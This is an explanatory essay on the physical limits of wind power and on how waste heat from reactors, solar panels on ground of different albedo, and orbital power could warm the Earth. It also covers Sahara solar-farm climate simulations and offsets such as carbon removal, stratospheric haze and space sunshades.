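Less than 1% of the solar energy the Earth absorbs becomes wind. Kleidon (2020), in *Physical limits of wind energy within the atmosphere*, explains this by treating the atmosphere as a heat engine. The tropics absorb more sunlight than the poles, and the temperature difference drives winds that carry heat towards the poles. Stronger winds would carry more heat and so reduce that difference. The engine therefore has a maximum output, which Kleidon calculates at about 1.7 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. Estimates from observations are 2.1 to 2.5 watts per square metre.

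Turbines can capture only part of that, because they slow the wind they draw on. In Kleidon's model, they produce the most electricity when they exert two-thirds of the total drag on the air near the ground, which cuts the wind to 58% of its original speed. Power is force times speed, and the turbines lose about a third of what they take to turbulence in their wakes, so their share of the available energy is

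2/3 × 0.58 × 2/3 ≈ 26%.

Applied to about 2 watts per square metre, this gives roughly 0.5 watts, or 255 TW over the whole planet.

In *Wind speed reductions by large-scale wind turbine deployments lower turbine efficiencies*, Miller and Kleidon (2016) reached a similar figure by adding turbines to a climate model. Output peaked at 270 TW worldwide and 49 TW on land. The land figure is about 13 times today's electricity but only 2.6 times today's primary energy. Wind speeds over land fell by 44%. Because the energy in wind rises with the cube of its speed, each turbine produced only about a fifth as much as it would alone. Reaching the limit would therefore take five times as many turbines as their normal output suggests.

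Much higher estimates of wind power usually ignore how turbines slow the wind. Miller and Kleidon cite a 2012 study by Mark Jacobson and Cristina Archer, which estimated that turbines could supply 1,750 TW worldwide if wind speeds stayed at their present values. The estimate fell to 224 TW when the study included the slowing.

A small wind farm can generate more power per square metre than a fleet covering all land, because fresh wind reaches it from the surrounding country. The American wind farms described earlier average 0.7 to 1.5 watts per square metre, while Miller and Kleidon find that a fleet covering all land would average 0.37. Even the windy American Midwest would yield only about 1 watt per square metre if turbines filled the region.

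Some researchers hope to reach faster winds with turbines on kites. RadioLocman's *Enough Wind to Power Global Energy Demand* reports a study that found more than 400 TW available near the surface and more than 1,800 TW in the whole atmosphere. The second figure is hard to believe, since the observed 2.1 to 2.5 watts of wind energy per square metre amount to at most 1,300 TW in total. Kleidon cites simulations in which turbines in the jet streams, the fast winds about ten kilometres up, yielded less than 50 TW and cut the atmosphere's production of wind by a third.

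Wind power near its limit would also change the climate. *Estimating maximum global land surface wind power extractability and associated climatic consequences* (Miller, Gans and Kleidon, 2011) uses three methods to estimate the most wind power that could be extracted on land, with results between 18 and 68 TW. In the paper's climate model, some effects of extracting that much were as large as those of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air.

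Hydropower has less room still, since dams could supply perhaps three or four times the 0.5 TW they produce now.

### Waste heat

A reactor that delivers one watt of electricity releases about two watts of heat at the plant. Almost all of the electricity then becomes waste heat too, as motor parts rub, chips warm up and smelted metal cools. A little of the energy remains stored in materials.

Today's energy use of 19 TW, spread over the Earth's surface, comes to

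19 × 10¹² W / 5.1 × 10¹⁴ m² ≈ 0.04 watts per square metre.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) puts the warming effect of the long-lived greenhouse gases people have added to the air at about 3.3 watts per square metre. Waste heat adds about 1.1% of that, so it is a negligible cause of global warming today. But Balbi and Lingam (2024) calculate in *Waste Heat and Habitability* that if energy use kept growing exponentially, waste heat would eventually cause a planet like the Earth to lose its liquid water.

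If fission or fusion raised primary energy use a hundredfold, waste heat would reach 3.7 watts per square metre. The IPCC puts the effect of doubling carbon dioxide at about 3.9 watts per square metre and the resulting warming at about 3°C. A hundredfold rise would therefore eventually warm the world by nearly 3°C, on top of the warming from greenhouse gases.

This rule of thumb, about 0.8°C of warming for each extra watt per square metre, accounts for both the heat the Earth radiates and climate feedbacks. The heat an object radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature, so the Earth would need to warm by only about 0.3°C to shed an extra watt per square metre if nothing else changed. But warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps heat, and melting ice exposes darker ground and sea. Such feedbacks nearly triple the warming, but their size is uncertain, and the rule becomes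 unreliable beyond a few degrees.

Reactors that supplied a hundred times today's *electricity* would add less heat than a hundredfold rise in primary energy. They would deliver 370 TW and release about 1,100 TW of heat, enough to warm the Earth by 1.7°C. At ten times today's electricity, the warming would be under 0.2°C, so Shulman is right that fission could grow a long way before its heat became a serious problem. At a thousand times, reactors would add 22 watts per square metre, or about 17°C of warming by the simple rule.

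The oceans would delay much of this warming for decades, so a fast-growing economy could pass a dangerous level of waste heat long before anyone felt the full effect. Waste heat stops adding to the warming as soon as people turn the machines off, whereas carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries. The warmed oceans would still take longer to cool.

### When solar panels add heat

Solar panels generate electricity from light that has already reached the Earth, so they add heat only where they absorb more sunlight than the ground beneath them did. The difference depends on albedo, the share of sunlight that a surface reflects. If the ground has an albedo *a*, the panel has an albedo *p*, and the panel delivers a share *e* of the sunlight as electricity, the heat added per watt of electricity is

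(*a* − *p*) / *e*.

The electricity doesn't need a separate term, because it comes from the absorbed light and becomes heat when someone uses it. The spacing between rows doesn't matter, because the gaps keep their old albedo.

The next table assumes that panels reflect 10% of sunlight and deliver 20% as electricity, as in Binder's design.

| Source | Sunlight the surface reflected before | Heat added per watt of electricity | Eventual warming at 100 times today's electricity |
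|---|---|---|---|
| Fission or fusion plant with a steam turbine | – | 3 watts | 1.7°C |
| Panels on bright desert | 40% | 1.5 watts | 0.8°C |
| Panels on grassland or cropland | 20% | 0.5 watts | 0.3°C |
| Panels on open sea | 6% | −0.2 watts | −0.1°C |

For the same electricity, panels on bright sand add half as much heat as a reactor, and panels on darker land add a sixth as much. Panels probably add even less than these figures, because air and clouds stop some of the light that bright ground reflects from leaving the Earth. Balbi and Lingam also use albedo to calculate the heat from solar power, but they leave out panel efficiency, so their result is a lower bound on that heat. A panel that converts a fifth of the light needs five times the area of a perfect one, so it darkens five times as much ground.

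Heat therefore complicates the choice of where to build solar panels. Deserts have strong sunlight and few residents, but many are among the brightest land on Earth, so dark panels there would absorb much more sunlight than the ground they cover. Panels on farmland would add less heat, but people need that land for food. Dark, stony deserts avoid both problems and would be the best places to start.

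Covering all the world's land with solar panels would add very roughly 3,000 TW of heat if the land reflects 20% of sunlight on average, enough for 4°C or 5°C of warming. Panels on the oceans could offset much of that because water is darker than the panels. Shulman similarly says that panels are about as reflective as the Earth on average but would warm it if they covered ice and snow. Considering reflectivity alone, solar power could grow a thousandfold with little net heating. But covering the oceans would kill most marine life and stop most of the evaporation that feeds clouds, which reflect more sunlight than any other part of the planet.

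### Simulations of solar farms in the Sahara

Climate models can include the effects on wind and rain that such arithmetic leaves out. In *Impacts of Large-Scale Sahara Solar Farms on Global Climate and Vegetation Cover*, Lu and colleagues (2021) simulated solar farms covering different shares of the desert. In a Western Sydney University article, *Solar panels in Sahara could boost renewable energy*, members of the team report the warming they found.

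| Share of the Sahara covered | Local warming | Global warming in the model | Global warming from the albedo formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.5°C | 0.16°C | 0.16°C |
| 50% | 2.5°C | 0.39°C | 0.41°C |

The last column uses the bright-desert figures above and 40 watts of electricity per square metre. The agreement is closer than such a rough method would normally give, and some of it must be luck, but it suggests that the formula gives the right scale. At 40 watts per square metre, 20% of the Sahara would supply about 72 TW, nearly 20 times today's electricity supply.

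Some regions could change more than the average warming suggests. In the model, the hotter desert shifted rainfall patterns, which caused drought in the Amazon and damaged its forest. More heat also flowed towards the poles and melted Arctic sea ice. A country that covered part of the Sahara with solar panels could therefore harm people on another continent even if the world as a whole barely warmed.

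Nearby regions might benefit from more rain. *Climate model shows large-scale wind and solar farms in the Sahara increase rain and vegetation* (Li et al., 2018) simulated farms across the whole desert and found that rainfall more than doubled. The increase was especially large in the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara. Darker ground heats the air, which rises and draws in moisture, and the rain feeds plants that darken the ground further. CleanTechnica's *Large-Scale Wind & Solar Development Could Reshape The Sahara* (2018) gives the simulated output as 79 TW of solar power and 3 TW of wind.

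Li and colleagues found only small effects on rainfall in other deserts, so spreading solar farms over several of them looks safer than filling the Sahara. These results come from individual models, and rainfall is one of the things climate models predict least reliably. The warming is more certain because it follows from simple physics.

### Fusion, orbital power and heat

Fusion would remove the limits on fuel but not the limit on heat. A fusion plant that boils water adds about as much heat per watt of electricity as a fission plant. A machine like Helion's, which aims to draw electricity straight from the plasma, might add less than half as much. But even a perfect generator would add one watt of heat for each watt of electricity, twice as much as solar panels on farmland.

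Power beamed from orbit also brings in energy that would otherwise have missed the Earth, as Balbi and Lingam point out for sunlight redirected from space. Energy lost on the satellite stays in space, but nearly all the energy in the beam becomes heat on Earth. With the illustrative efficiencies used earlier, a microwave system would add about 1.4 watts of heat per watt of electricity, roughly as much as solar panels in a bright desert. An infrared laser would add about 2.7 watts, nearly as much as a reactor. Neither system could raise the limit on energy use on the ground.

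Using the energy in orbit keeps most of the heat away from the Earth. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) argues for moving data centres off the planet for this reason, provided that each one computes for long enough to make up for the heat of its launch. That condition is easy to meet, because within about two months a satellite could generate as much energy as its rocket fuel contained. From 600 kilometres up, the Earth fills about 30% of the sky, so a satellite that radiated equally in all directions would send about 30% of its heat to the Earth. Turning its radiators edge-on to the Earth would avoid most of that heating.

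Zhu and Zhu are less convincing on two other points. They treat solar power on the ground as adding no heat, which ignores albedo. They also hope that AI could offset its own heat by cutting waste elsewhere, but all human energy use today produces only 19 TW of heat, so eliminating all of it would offset about 1% of a hundredfold rise.

Moving industry off the planet would greatly raise the limit on total energy use. Davidson and colleagues estimate that solar power in space could capture about a billion times as much energy as solar power on Earth. Computing could move first, but the combined energy use of mines, farms and buildings on Earth would still have to stay within the Earth's limit.

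### Offsetting the heat

Changing the panels is the simplest way to reduce the heat from solar power. About a fifth of the energy in sunlight has wavelengths too long for silicon to use, and today's panels absorb much of it as heat. A coating that reflected those wavelengths could raise a panel's albedo from 10% to nearly 30%, which would cut the heat added in a bright desert from 1.5 watts per watt of electricity to about 0.5. Panels that converted 30% of sunlight to electricity instead of 20% would cut it to 1 watt without any coating.

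The heat from reactors would have to be offset somewhere else. Painting or covering dark land so that it reflected 70% of sunlight instead of 20% would reflect about 100 more watts per square metre. Offsetting the heat from reactors that supplied a hundred times today's electricity would take 11 million square kilometres of this land, an area larger than Canada. Tightly packed solar panels could generate the same electricity on about 9 million square kilometres, so at this scale nuclear power would lose its advantage of needing little land.

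Removing carbon dioxide from the air would let more heat escape to space. Returning from 430 parts per million to the pre-industrial 280 would offset about 1,200 TW of waste heat, slightly more than those reactors would release. This would require removing more than 2,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, equal to over 50 years of emissions at the present rate. It could not be repeated, because going much lower would starve plants.

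Blocking sunlight would be faster. In 1991 the volcano Pinatubo put about 15 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the upper atmosphere, and the haze cooled the world by about half a degree for a year or so. Aircraft could spread similar particles, though the haze would also change rainfall. Because the haze falls out within a year or two, the flights would have to continue for as long as the heat did. If they stopped, the suppressed warming would return within a few years.

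A sunshade in space would avoid putting anything in the air. The astronomer Roger Angel estimated in 2006 that a cloud of small screens between the Earth and the Sun, weighing about 20 million tonnes in total, could block 1.8% of sunlight. That would offset about 2,200 TW of heat, slightly more than the heat that a hundredfold rise in primary energy use would add. The screens would weigh only as much as 2 TW of SpaceX's planned satellites, so an industry able to build power stations in orbit on a large scale could probably build the shade too. Lifting the screens just to low orbit would take 200,000 Starship loads.

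Compounding growth would soon exceed any fixed offset. If a shade cancelled the waste heat of an economy 100 times the size of today's, a second shade of the same size would be needed once that economy doubled. With today's temperature and atmosphere, the Earth radiates about 123,000 TW. Waste heat could reach that level without warming the planet only if people blocked all the sunlight. This limit is about 6,500 times today's primary energy use, and an economy that doubled its waste heat every two years would reach it in about 25 years.

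Industry can move to another country to avoid limits on land and permits, but moving elsewhere on Earth does not avoid the limit on heat. Shulman has suggested that countries might one day receive quotas for emitting heat, perhaps in proportion to their populations. Quotas would favour solar panels on dark ground over reactors, and give the owners of data centres a reason to pay to launch them into space. Governments would have to agree on quotas before the heat became obvious, which would leave them only a few years if industry was doubling every year or two.
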